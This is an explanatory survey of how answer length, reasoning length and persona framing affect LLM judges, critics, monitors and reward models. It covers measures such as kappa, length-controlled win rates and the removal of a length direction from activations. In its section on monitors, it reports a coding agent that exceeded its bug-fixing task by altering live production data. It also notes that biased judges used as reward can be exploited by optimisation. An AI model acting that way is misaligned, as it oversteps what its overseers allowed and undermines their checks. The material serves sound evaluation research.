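# How length and persona affect the reliability of AI-written judgments, critiques and monitor reports

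## What AI-written oversight is and how its reliability is measured

AI-written oversight is the use of language models to evaluate the work of other AI systems. It includes both the evaluating models' decisions and the text they write to support them. Developers rely on it where human assessment would cost too much or take too long. They have to decide how much the overseeing model should write and whether to give it a role, such as a senior physician or a strict examiner. Whether a longer explanation or a more expert voice leads to a better verdict depends on how "better" is defined and measured.

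### Judges, critics and monitors

An LLM judge is a language model that scores an answer or chooses between answers. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe it as a function of two inputs: the samples under evaluation and a context of instructions, criteria and perhaps worked examples. The judge gives a single sample a score or a label, picks the better of two, and ranks three or more. Its decision is called the verdict, and its written reasons are called the rationale. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) contains a typical prompt, in which the judge reads an answer to an open question about personality, scores it from 1 to 5 and cites three to five verbatim quotations as evidence. The final score is the average of three separate runs.

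A critic is a language model that writes a critique, which is a description of the faults in a piece of work. Given code that averages a list of numbers, a critic might write that the code divides by zero when the list is empty. Critics and judges overlap. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) counts critique writing as one common form of LLM judging, and in *Counsel* (2026), a dataset built from the work of AI agents, the judges write the critiques.

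A monitor is a language model that reads another system's actions or reasoning and flags or scores problems. Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) tested 16 models as monitors. In one episode, a coding agent was asked to fix a bug and write tests, but it ran the full production pipeline and made changes to live data that were hard to reverse. On a severity scale from 1 to 10, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the episode 2, Claude Opus 4.8 scored it 5 and GPT-5.5 scored it 7, while the reference score was 8. A company that sends every episode scored 7 or above to a person would have caught this one with GPT-5.5 and missed it with either Claude model.

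AI-written oversight has three main uses. Benchmarks average verdicts into a ranking of models. Training pipelines turn verdicts into rewards, which push a model toward whatever the judge scores highly. Critiques and monitor reports often go to people. For example, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists a sequence that starts with activation probes, which read signals inside the model, continues with a model-based reviewer and further automated investigation, and ends with a human response.

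How much an error matters depends on how the judgment is used. In a benchmark average, random mistakes partly cancel out, but a consistent bias does not. Bias is even more harmful in training, because an optimiser can exploit an error that always runs in one direction, a point *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) makes about lenient judges of code. If a judge that favoured long answers were used as a source of reward, it would train a model to write long answers.

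### Where length and persona enter

Length can affect a judgment first through the text that the judge reads. Length bias is a change in the verdict caused by the length of that text when its useful content stays the same. Long text can also mislead a judge without this bias because it is hard to follow. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), LLM judges agreed well with human annotators on three narrower checks of a coding agent's behaviour, such as whether it had left its environment intact, but struggled to decide whether the agent had followed its instructions, which requires tracking every action across a long log.

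A reasoning budget limits the length of a judge's own reasoning. It is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) that the judge may write before it must give its verdict. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) includes the budget in its definition of a judge and compares a budget of 10 tokens, enough for a one-word verdict, with one of 8,192 tokens, enough to reason step by step.

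Finally, the reader sees a rationale, critique or report. A longer one takes more time to read and may change how much the reader trusts it. If the judge writes this text before the verdict, the same words can serve as both reasoning and explanation, which is one reason experiments on "longer judgments" are easy to misread.

Persona framing is an instruction that gives the judge, critic or monitor an identity, expertise or attitude. An expert persona tells the model that it has professional knowledge, as when the personality prompt described above opens by calling the model a personality psychology expert. A stance persona sets how severe the model should be. *Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026), for example, assigns Strict Judge and Lenient Judge personas to the same model. A demographic persona gives the model an age, gender, nationality or similar trait, as in "you are a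 retired farmer from northern Italy".

These framings need different tests. The test of an expert persona is whether it produces more correct verdicts. A stance persona can lower every score by a point without making the judge any better at telling good work from bad. A demographic persona is usually meant to reproduce the ratings that a certain group would give, so its ratings should be compared with those of people from that group rather than with a single answer key for everyone.

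### Accuracy, faithfulness and auditability

A judge's reliability can mean its accuracy, faithfulness or auditability. Accuracy is how closely its verdicts match the correct ones. Faithfulness is the degree to which a rationale states what actually produced the verdict. Auditability is how well and how quickly a person using the rationale can tell correct verdicts from wrong ones. A sign of poor auditability is over-reliance, which means accepting a model's verdict when it is wrong.

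An invented example shows how these can differ. A judge compares two answers to a question about the price of an 80-dollar coat after a 20 percent discount. One explains percentages over four paragraphs and arrives at 64 dollars, and the other gives 60 dollars in one line. The judge picks the long answer and writes that 20 percent of 80 is 16, which leaves 64, and that the short answer subtracted 20 dollars instead of 20 percent. The verdict is accurate, and a reader can audit it in seconds by redoing the sum.

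An experimenter then pads the wrong answer with harmless remarks and trims the right one to a single line that still gives the sum. The judge switches to 60 dollars and gives an equally fluent reason. Length evidently determined both verdicts, so the first rationale was unfaithful even though every statement in it was true.

The order of the output matters because a language model generates each word based on the words before it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* warns that when the score comes first, the model commits to a number and then generates reasoning to justify it. The personality prompt, for example, tells the judge to analyse first and then pick a score, but its output template puts the score before the evidence and reasoning. A model that simply filled in the template would choose the score before writing any analysis.

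Measurement theory uses "reliability" more narrowly. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) separates test-retest reliability, the stability of repeated measurements, from construct validity, whether an instrument measures what it is supposed to measure. A stable judge can still make the same mistake repeatedly. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) found that the small model Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 out of 1 for agreement with itself across repeated runs. They showed it each pair of answers in both orders, so a judge unaffected by position would have chosen the answer shown first and the answer shown second equally often. Qwen's choices were 19 percentage points away from that even split.

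### The measures

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match a known answer, so it depends heavily on where that answer comes from. Laddha and colleagues use a program that checks a student's final answer against the reference. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* uses the majority label of three annotators on 200 cases. Apollo Research uses a multi-stage pipeline of language models that has access to which fault each case contains. It concedes that this is circular, because a monitor does well by agreeing with other models.

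Raw accuracy also flatters a judge when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose that 90 of 100 answers are good and 10 are faulty. A judge that approves everything scores 90 percent. So does a judge that wrongly rejects 5 good answers, catches 5 faulty ones and lets the other 5 through. Cohen's kappa separates them:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

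Chance agreement is the agreement two raters would reach if each assigned labels at random in its own usual proportions. For the judge that approves everything, chance agreement is already 0.90, so kappa is 0. The other judge approves 90 answers and rejects 10, the same totals as the answer key. Its chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and its kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44.

Chance agreement may not fully explain a published gap between percent agreement and kappa. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of paired answers with expert human judgments, Norman and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 84.9 percent of human labels but had a kappa of only 0.511. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third. With that much chance agreement, however, 84.9 percent would give a kappa of about 0.77. The rest of the gap probably arises because their percentage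 excludes pairs that people called ties, while the kappa appears to include them.

Precision and recall suit the search for rare faults better than accuracy does. For example, a monitor might review 1,000 agent sessions, of which 10 are harmful, and flag 40, of which 8 are harmful. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 20 percent. Its recall, the share of harmful sessions that it flags, is 80 percent. Its accuracy is 96.6 percent, but a monitor that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 99 percent. For a critique, precision is the share of listed faults that are real and recall is the share of real faults that are listed, so a longer list may raise recall but lower precision.

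Scores on a scale need other measures. Spearman correlation compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1. Root-mean-square error (RMSE) compares the scores themselves. It is the square root of the average squared error, so large errors weigh more. If people give four essays 2, 3, 4 and 5, a judge that gives 1, 2, 3 and 4 ranks them exactly right and has a Spearman correlation of 1, but its RMSE is 1 because every score is off by one. A judge that gives 3, 2, 5 and 4 has the same RMSE but a Spearman correlation of only 0.6.

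The right measure depends on how the scores will be used. Apollo Research points out that a ranking is enough to find the 50 worst sessions, but a rule that sends every session scoring above 8 to review depends on the scores themselves being accurate. Apollo measures that accuracy by mean absolute error, the average size of the errors without squaring. A persona can make scores less accurate while barely changing the ranking. When Song and colleagues gave judges of Korean essays a strict role, the judges marked the essays too low, and RMSE against human scores rose from 0.644 to 0.973. They still ranked the essays about as well as before, with Spearman correlation falling only from 0.504 to 0.499.

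### Correlation and controlled tests

Norman and colleagues look for an effect of length by correlating the difference in length between two answers with the judge's choice. This correlation alone can't establish length bias, because length is also correlated with other properties of an answer. If the longer answer in 70 of 100 pairs is better because it includes a necessary step, a perfect judge will pick the longer answer 70 times, producing a clear correlation without any length bias.

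The opposite error is equally possible. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined RewardBench, a benchmark whose length control kept the preferred response no longer than the rejected one. The control overcorrected, so the shorter response is the correct one in 59.7 percent of pairs. A perfect judge would therefore appear to prefer shorter responses, and a judge biased toward longer ones could show no correlation with length at all. The same caution applies to the length of a judge's reasoning. If a judge writes more about hard cases, long reasoning will accompany errors it did not cause.

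A padding test isolates the effect of length by adding words to an answer without adding content. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) add one fixed, innocuous string to answers and report a verbosity bias of roughly 0.13 for the MiniMax models. One of these models, M2.7, had a length correlation of 0.0004 in the audit by Norman and colleagues. The two results don't contradict each other, because they use different benchmarks and scales, but the correlation alone would have suggested that length hardly mattered.

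Padding tests are not enough on their own, because a judge that gives every answer a 4 passes all of them. Truncation tests remove content that the answer needs, so the correct verdict changes and the judge's verdict should change too. Chen and colleagues formalise what the two tests measure as invariance, the chance that a verdict stays the same after an edit that should not matter, and sensitivity, the chance that it changes after an edit that should. A judge that always gives the same verdict has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0.

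The study's own edits were small changes to scientific claims, such as deleting a hedge or widening a finding from one river basin to all basins, and human annotators decided which edits changed the correct verdict. A comparison of seven judges at matched invariance gave an invariance of 0.945 and a sensitivity of 0.319. Whether an edit should matter also depends on the criterion. Padding is irrelevant to whether an answer is correct, but a judge of concision is right to penalise it.

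To test a persona, an experimenter changes the role and keeps the judged text, rubric, scale and model fixed, as Song and colleagues did. A neutral prompt for comparison is hard to write. Their supposedly neutral prompt for judging summaries contained the phrase "strict and consistent evaluator", so they compared their strict persona with a baseline that was already somewhat strict. A persona also makes the prompt longer, so a careful comparison would use a role-free instruction of similar length.

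A seeded error is a fault that an experimenter inserts on purpose so that detection can be measured against a known answer. *trajectory-judge* (2026) cites tests that use this method on judges that read dialogues and the records of research agents. Apollo Research used a language model to insert failures such as exposed passwords and unauthorised deletions into real coding sessions, filtered out implausible results and kept 2,904 sessions. Each monitor was told which type of failure to grade, but not what the language model had inserted, where, or how severe it was meant to be.

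Seeding faults works better for measuring recall than precision. The experimenter knows which faults were planted, but real work usually contains others, so a critic that reports a genuine unplanted fault will appear to have raised a false alarm. Severe faults are also hard to plant convincingly. Only 45 of Apollo's sessions reached the top of the severity scale.

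## How the length of an answer changes the verdict on it

Longer answers often deserve higher scores. A student who works through a maths problem usually writes more than one who guesses, and a warning about a dangerous interaction makes an answer about a medicine longer. People therefore often choose the longer answer for good reasons, but a model trained on their choices can learn to treat length itself as a sign of quality.

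Padding exploits the use of length as a sign of quality. Restating the question or repeating a conclusion takes almost no effort, whereas supplying a missing step takes knowledge. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that length predicts human preferences at first, but less well as developers optimise for the score. Their example is AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to 805 everyday instructions. Its designers initially didn't control for length because people in their data also preferred longer answers. The benchmark then became a public leaderboard, and developers could raise a model's rank by making it wordier.

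This mechanism also suggests that the bias should be worst when a judge can't check the content of an answer. The judge then has only surface features to go on, and length is one of the easiest to detect.

### Length-controlled win rates

Two early papers on LLM judging, both from 2023, described judges that favoured longer answers. One, by Zheng and colleagues, introduced MT-Bench, and the other was Saito and colleagues' *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*.

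Dubois and colleagues showed that a developer could easily raise a model's score on AlpacaEval by prompting it for longer answers. In this benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo judges each answer against one from a baseline model, which is also GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate is the average probability that the judge prefers the tested model's answer, so the baseline scores 50 percent against itself by construction. The baseline's win rate rose to 64.3 percent when the researchers told it to answer in as much detail as possible, and fell to 22.9 percent when they asked for concise answers.

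Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. It fits a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

P(judge prefers model m) = logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(ΔL / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ]

The function logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The first term is the difference in overall strength between model m and the baseline b. In the second term, ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the size of the length effect, which the regression estimates separately for each model. The tanh function levels off, so each extra word has less effect than the one before. The third term accounts for the instruction's difficulty, γₓ, which may affect the two models differently. To get the length-controlled win rate, the researchers set the second term to zero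 and average the resulting probabilities over all instructions.

Suppose a model is weaker than the baseline, with a strength difference of −0.4, and its φ is 0.8. On an instruction where the third term is zero, its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is 0.8 × tanh(1) = 0.61, the sum is 0.21, and the predicted chance of winning is 55 percent. Without the length term, the sum is −0.4 and the chance is 40 percent.

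With this correction, the baseline model's win rate varied only from 41.9 to 51.6 percent across the same prompts. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, climbed 20 places on the leaderboard. The new ranking was also closer to that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, although the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

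Other models remained sensitive to the prompt. Claude 2.1 ranged from 9.2 to 24.4 percent before the correction and from 18.2 to 30.3 percent after it. Some of the remaining gap may be justified, since a concise answer can leave out something useful. But if a model's longer answers win because they contain more useful information, the correction removes credit for that information as well as for padding.

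The regression can separate length from strength only if a model gives both long and short answers. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check this. If the length term in the example above were 0.61 on every instruction, a strength of −0.4 with that term would predict the same verdicts as a strength of 0.21 with no length effect. The corrected win rate would be 40 percent in the first case and 55 percent in the second, and no amount of data of this kind could show which is right.

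The correction also created a new way to cheat. A developer could cut short a model's answers to questions it handles badly, so that the regression would attribute the losses to length and remove them. Dubois and colleagues counter this with a mild penalty on large values of φ, which makes the regression use the model's strength to explain poor results before it uses length.

### Why two audits of the same judges disagree

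More recent audits disagree sharply about length bias. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges, including models released as late as March 2026, on MT-Bench and found a length bias below 0.011 for every one. They conclude that length has become a much smaller practical concern, though they limit this conclusion to the single comparison prompt they used. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five judges and found that three favoured longer text, one was close to neutral and one leaned toward concise text. All five also appear in the larger audit, so the choice of models does not explain the difference.

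| Judge | Correlation of length with verdict (Norman and colleagues) | Preference for padded answers (Soumik) | Accuracy on truncation pairs (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | 1.00 |

The studies reach different results because they define bias differently. Norman and colleagues define it as the correlation between length and verdict. In many MT-Bench pairs, one answer is better for reasons unrelated to length, and those reasons can settle the verdict. A judge that used length only to break near-ties would therefore have a low correlation.

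Soumik's test uses only near-ties. For each of 50 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a base answer and an expanded version that added elaboration but no new facts. The base answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one. Llama's score of +0.44 could come from choosing the longer answer in 30 pairs, choosing the shorter in 8 and declaring 12 ties.

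A correlation near zero does not rule out a bias, as the RewardBench example showed. The differences between the correlations in the table also mean little, because with 2,391 pairs, chance alone typically moves a correlation by about 0.02, more than the table's whole range.

The padding test is also limited by its small size. Claude Sonnet 4's score of −0.12 is a margin of six pairs out of 50, and a judge that chose at random would produce a margin at least that large about half the time. The margins of 22 pairs for Llama and 20 for Gemini 2.5 Pro are well beyond what chance would usually produce. The test is therefore good evidence that some judges reward padding, but only weak evidence that Claude Sonnet 4 penalises it. Part of the preference for padding may also be defensible, since a beginner might find an answer with more explanation easier to follow.

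For the truncation pairs, Soumik cut 25 long answers to about 40 percent of their length, so the longer version was more complete. The judges chose the longer version in 88 to 100 percent of cases. This shows that GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which did not favor padded answers, do not reject long text in general. The result is less informative about the other three judges, because a judge that always chose the longer answer would also score 100 percent.

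If longer answers also contain more headings and lists, an audit that ignores formatting may count a preference for formatting as a preference for length. Soumik gave the judges the same content as plain prose and with markdown headings and lists, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for the formatted version was +0.76, well above its preference for padding.

Soumik ran the experiments between April and June 2025, so they describe older judges. For most of the newer judges in the larger audit, the evidence is only correlational. However, Yang and colleagues used a padding test to find the bias in the MiniMax models, which is a reason to doubt that the problem has gone away.

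### Removing the length direction from a reward model

A reward model scores each answer with a single number, and training pushes a language model toward high-scoring answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on grade-school maths problems, where an answer can be made longer without changing whether it is correct. For each problem they prepared an incorrect answer (184 words on average), a correct answer of similar length (171 words) and a verbose rewrite of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model with no length bias would prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct answer was concise or verbose.

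The table shows the percentage of the time each model preferred the correct answer before and after the researchers removed a "length direction" from its internal activations.

| Reward model | Concise correct answer, before | Concise, after | Verbose correct answer, before | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 | 45.8 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 78.9 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
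| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 81.9 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 75.3 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, could not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones of similar length. Its accuracy reached 83.7 percent only when the correct answer was much longer, so it was responding to length rather than correctness. The four newer models had the opposite bias, because their developers had curated the training data to discourage verbosity and overcorrected. AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the wrong answer to a padded correct one in 44 percent of cases. Some of the penalty for verbosity may have been fair, because a small language model wrote the verbose versions and could have introduced mistakes.

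The removal relies on the idea that a model represents some properties as directions in its activations, which are the lists of numbers it computes while processing a text. The researchers first run the reward model on verbose and concise correct answers to the same questions and record the activations at the last token. They average the activations for each group, subtract the concise average from the verbose one and scale the result to length 1. This gives the length direction, p. When the model scores a new answer with activations h, they subtract the part of h that lies along p before the model calculates its reward:

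h′ = h − (p · h) p

Suppose activations had only two dimensions and p = (0.6, 0.8). A concise answer has activations (1.0, 0.5), and a padded version has (2.2, 2.1). Their dot products with p are 1.0 and 3.0. Subtracting 1.0 × p from the first and 3.0 × p from the second leaves (0.4, −0.3) in both cases, so the two answers get the same reward. Real activations have far more dimensions, and padding changes some of them in ways that p does not capture.

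The removal worked well for three of the four newer models, shrinking the gap between concise and verbose answers from 11.8 to 3.0 points for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, from 13.9 to 3.1 points for Skywork-Qwen-8B and from 25.0 to 6.4 points for AllenAI-Llama-8B. For Skywork-Llama-8B, accuracy on verbose answers rose by only 2.1 points, which was not statistically significant. DeBERTa lost its bias, but its accuracy on verbose answers fell below 50 percent, because removing length does not make a model able to recognise a correct answer.

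Removing one direction can leave information about length behind even where the gap shrinks, because a model may represent length along several directions. In a related test, the researchers removed a single direction from each model and trained a simple classifier on what remained. For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, the classifier still ranked a verbose answer above a concise one 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

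A direction learned from maths problems may also work poorly on other tasks. On RewardBench 2, a broader test of reward models, removing the direction cut DeBERTa's correlation between length and reward from 0.61 to 0.07. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, it raised the correlation from 0.37 to 0.44, while accuracy fell from 79.8 to 77.9 percent. Fein and colleagues interpret the higher correlation as correcting the model's excessive penalty on length. But the correlation was already positive before the removal, even though the model penalised length in maths. Either the longer answers in RewardBench 2 were better, or the effect of length on the model's rewards depends on the task, in which case a single adjustment can't be right for both.

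The practical benefit was small when the researchers used the reward models to pick the best of 64 answers to each maths problem. Average accuracy rose from 62.1 to 62.8 percent, and DeBERTa accounted for all the gain. The other four models changed by at most 0.2 points.

The researchers also compared their method with one by Huang and colleagues, which estimates the overall relation between length and reward and adjusts the scores to remove it. Across all answers to a set of AlpacaEval prompts, Huang's method cut the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the average was 0.116, slightly higher than the 0.10 before any correction. The correlation among answers to the same prompt is the one that matters when a reward model picks the best answer, because the model compares only answers to that prompt. Fein and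 colleagues see a similar limitation in length-controlled win rates, which adjust for length across all instructions together and may be wrong for a particular one.

### When the judge sees the answerer's reasoning

Many models now write long reasoning before they answer, and a developer can show this reasoning to the judge. The reasoning may contain useful evidence, but it also surrounds a wrong answer with fluent text. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, showed ten judges the answers that a small model, Qwen3-8B, gave to 500 factual questions, first alone and then with its reasoning. Only 23.2 percent of the answers were correct. The judges had to judge each answer without writing any reasoning of their own.

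Qwen3-8B itself, acting as the judge, accepted half of the wrong answers without seeing the reasoning and 86 percent after seeing it. Seeing the reasoning lowered its accuracy from 58.2 to 33.2 percent. The other six judges that the researchers classed as weak also became less accurate. This may be partly because reasoning can stay coherent after an early mistake. When asked about the woman in a Green Day music video, the answering model placed the song on the wrong album, then built a plausible story that ended with the wrong name.

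The reasoning affected the three strong judges differently. DeepSeek-V3.1's accuracy rose from 63.4 to 76.2 percent, and it accepted 23 percent of the wrong answers, down from 45 percent. GPT-4o's accuracy stayed at 74.0 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 75.8 to 84.0 percent, but mainly because it became stricter. It accepted 8 percent of the wrong answers instead of 29 percent, and it rejected 44 percent of the correct ones instead of 9 percent. This raised its accuracy because most of the answers were wrong. If half the answers had been correct, the same rates would have lowered its accuracy from 81 to 74 percent.

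On easy maths problems, the imbalance between correct and incorrect answers instead made weak judges look better than they were. Qwen3-8B answered 94 percent of these problems correctly, so a judge that approved every answer would have scored 94.0 percent. Showing Qwen3-8B the reasoning raised its accuracy as a judge from 75.2 to 94.6 percent, but it reached that score by approving 99 percent of the answers.

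When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and the reasoning, every judge, including the strong ones, accepted more answers after seeing the reasoning.

To test which features of the reasoning mattered, Tu and colleagues then inserted four true but irrelevant statements into it, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. Almost all the judges accepted fewer answers as a result, even though the reasoning was longer. With the statements at the start, acceptance fell from 91.0 to 61.0 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 48.6 to 18.4 percent for GPT-4o. With the statements at the end, it fell only to 86.0 and 39.2 percent. This suggests that the judges responded more to the coherence of the reasoning, especially at the beginning, than to the number of words.

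The final answers were the same as before, so the lower acceptance did not reflect better judgment. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted only 1 percent of the answers in this set when the irrelevant statements came first, although 44.8 percent were correct.

### What the usual remedies achieve

A common remedy is to make the judge analyse both answers step by step before it decides. In Soumik's tests, this made none of the five judges less favourable to padded answers. GPT-4o's preference for them rose from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude Sonnet 4's from −0.12 to +0.06, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at +0.40. A stronger version added a scoring rubric and ran each comparison in both orders. It reduced only Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference, to +0.32, and raised Llama's to +0.56.

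Even so, the stronger version raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human choices on MT-Bench from 58.0 to 69.5 percent. A prompt can make a judge more accurate overall but also more likely to favor padded answers, so higher agreement doesn't prove that length bias has fallen.

Telling the judge to ignore length is simpler still, but these studies did not measure its effect. None of Soumik's nine strategies includes such an instruction. Soumik recommends telling judges to disregard formatting, but did not test that instruction either. A proper test would run the same judge with and without the length instruction on both padded and truncated answers. It should include truncated answers because the judge could overcorrect and stop giving credit for completeness, much as the newer reward models overcorrected for verbosity.

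Another remedy is to penalise length during training. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a reward model's scores, minus either 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in an answer. The answers became shorter, but expressed confidence rose and accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, the same training changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

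The researchers attribute this to the penalty redirecting the training toward confidence, another feature that the reward model overvalued. Shorter answers also have less room for caveats and for working out the facts, and this simpler cause may have contributed.

Testing the reward model on a fixed set of answers would not reveal this side effect, because it appears only in the answers the language model writes after training. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published remedies for biases in this kind of training. None came with enough evidence to show that it removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere or overcorrecting. They recommend that developers also measure the correctness, length, confidence and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) of the answers a model gives after optimisation.

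## Whether a judge that reasons longer judges better

Step-by-step analysis rarely made Soumik's judges favour padding less, but a judge that reasons for longer might still reach more correct verdicts. A language model does about the same amount of computation for every token it writes, so a judge that writes out its reasoning can do more computation before its verdict than one limited to a single word. It can also work out one step, record the result and use it in the next. Longer reasoning is also risky, because if the judge misreads a number early on, everything it writes afterwards may build on the mistake.

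### Reasons before the verdict and reasons after it

Only reasoning that comes before the verdict can help in this way, however much the judge writes afterwards.

*LLM as a Scorer* (2024) tested whether models give different scores when they write their reasons before the score rather than after it. Various models scored 25 sets of AI-written dialogues ten times each. Scores were generally higher when the reasons came first, although the gap narrowed when the researchers removed a set of special rules from the prompt. They did not compare the scores with human ratings, so the experiment doesn't show which order is more accurate.

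In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), the model OLMo2-32B scored generated passages from 0 to 2, and its scores matched human ratings more closely when it gave them before the explanation. The researchers needed only the score, so this order also let them cut each judgment from about 150 tokens to 10.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) removed the explanation. On the easier of two test sets, this generally made judges less consistent, including many strong ones. On the harder set, weaker judges often became much less consistent, while a few of the best stayed the same or improved slightly. Consistency here includes whether a judge prefers the same answer when it compares two answers directly and when it scores them separately. The results do not show whether its preferences are right.

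*The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) found that judges began with one verdict and then argued their way to the other on up to 5.5 percent of pairs. The paper mainly examines a shortcut that reads the verdict from the probabilities of the judge's first token, before the judge writes anything. Three Qwen3 judges did not naturally begin with a verdict on 12 to 49 percent of pairs, and on those pairs the shortcut mostly picked whichever response came first. Across 924 such pairs from all the judges, swapping the two responses changed the shortcut's verdict 89.7 percent of the time, compared with 47.5 percent when the judge finished writing. Accuracy hardly changed in most conditions, probably because always picking the first response is right half the time and the judges were often close to guessing on these pairs. An experimenter who uses this shortcut could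 therefore attribute to the judge a position bias that the shortcut largely created.

### Small judges with 10 tokens and with 8,192

Laddha and colleagues compared two budgets by asking the judge for different kinds of reply. Their framework, SLMJury, covers 16 small judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The judges assessed answers to three sets of mathematics questions, two of science questions and three that the study calls general reasoning, which test choosing the best ending for a passage (HellaSwag), working out what a pronoun refers to (WinoGrande) and avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Two models, one of them also a judge, had each answered all 32,412 questions, so each configuration required 64,824 judgments.

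Each judge saw the question, a reference answer and the answer under assessment. It had to reply with one word when limited to 10 tokens, and explained its reasoning before giving a verdict when allowed 8,192. Both prompts told it to consider only the final answer. Three of the judges always reason first and would have used up 10 tokens before reaching a verdict, so only 13 took both tests. The table shows the average accuracy of these 13 judges, in percent, on the three mathematics sets and the three general sets.

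| Judge, in order of size | Maths, 10 tokens | Maths, 8,192 | General, 10 tokens | General, 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 75.6 | 86.7 | 62.6 | 70.7 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 38.0 | 67.0 | 47.2 | 63.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78.3 | 89.2 | 62.1 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.3 | 91.9 | 80.9 | 83.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 94.5 | 86.0 | 58.6 | 66.5 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 84.6 | 88.3 | 79.6 | 77.7 |
| Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 95.6 | 95.1 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
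| Qwen3-4B | 96.6 | 94.1 | 74.8 | 86.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.9 | 94.4 | 58.7 | 80.5 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 92.0 | 83.4 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.6 | 93.6 | 86.4 | 86.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.4 | 93.8 | 85.8 | 86.8 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 95.9 | 93.3 | 86.5 | 85.8 |

On mathematics, quick verdicts were more accurate for 8 of the 13 judges, usually by less than 3 points. The five judges that did better with reasoning all had about 3 billion parameters or fewer. Reasoning hurt Qwen2.5-3B the most, lowering its accuracy on GSM-Plus, a set of altered grade-school problems, from 96.01 to 85.50 percent. Its new errors were concentrated on answers with partly correct working and a wrong result, where it followed the student's argument instead of comparing the final answer with the reference.

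On general tasks, 8 of the 13 judges were more accurate when they reasoned. Laddha and colleagues highlight Qwen3-4B, whose accuracy on WinoGrande rose from 71.43 to 94.55 percent, and argue that working out what a pronoun refers to takes several steps. Other results make this explanation doubtful. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B scored 85.87 percent on WinoGrande with a quick verdict, and LLaMA-3.1-8B fell from 91.55 to 75.49 percent when it reasoned. The judges were also given the right answer, so they did not need to work out the pronoun themselves. The 23-point gain may mostly reflect an unusual weakness in Qwen3-4B's quick verdicts. For the three judges with the best quick verdicts on general tasks, the longer budget changed accuracy by less than a point.

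The difference between subjects may also come from the references, because the judge received a full worked solution in mathematics but only the answer in the other subjects.

Small differences in score also depend on how accurately the program that produced the answer key labeled each response. At the longer budget, six judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters all scored between 79.2 and 79.8 percent on HellaSwag. Errors in the program's labels would explain why such different judges scored almost the same. The study instead attributes the low scores to the common sense that HellaSwag demands, but comparing an answer with a reference takes little common sense.

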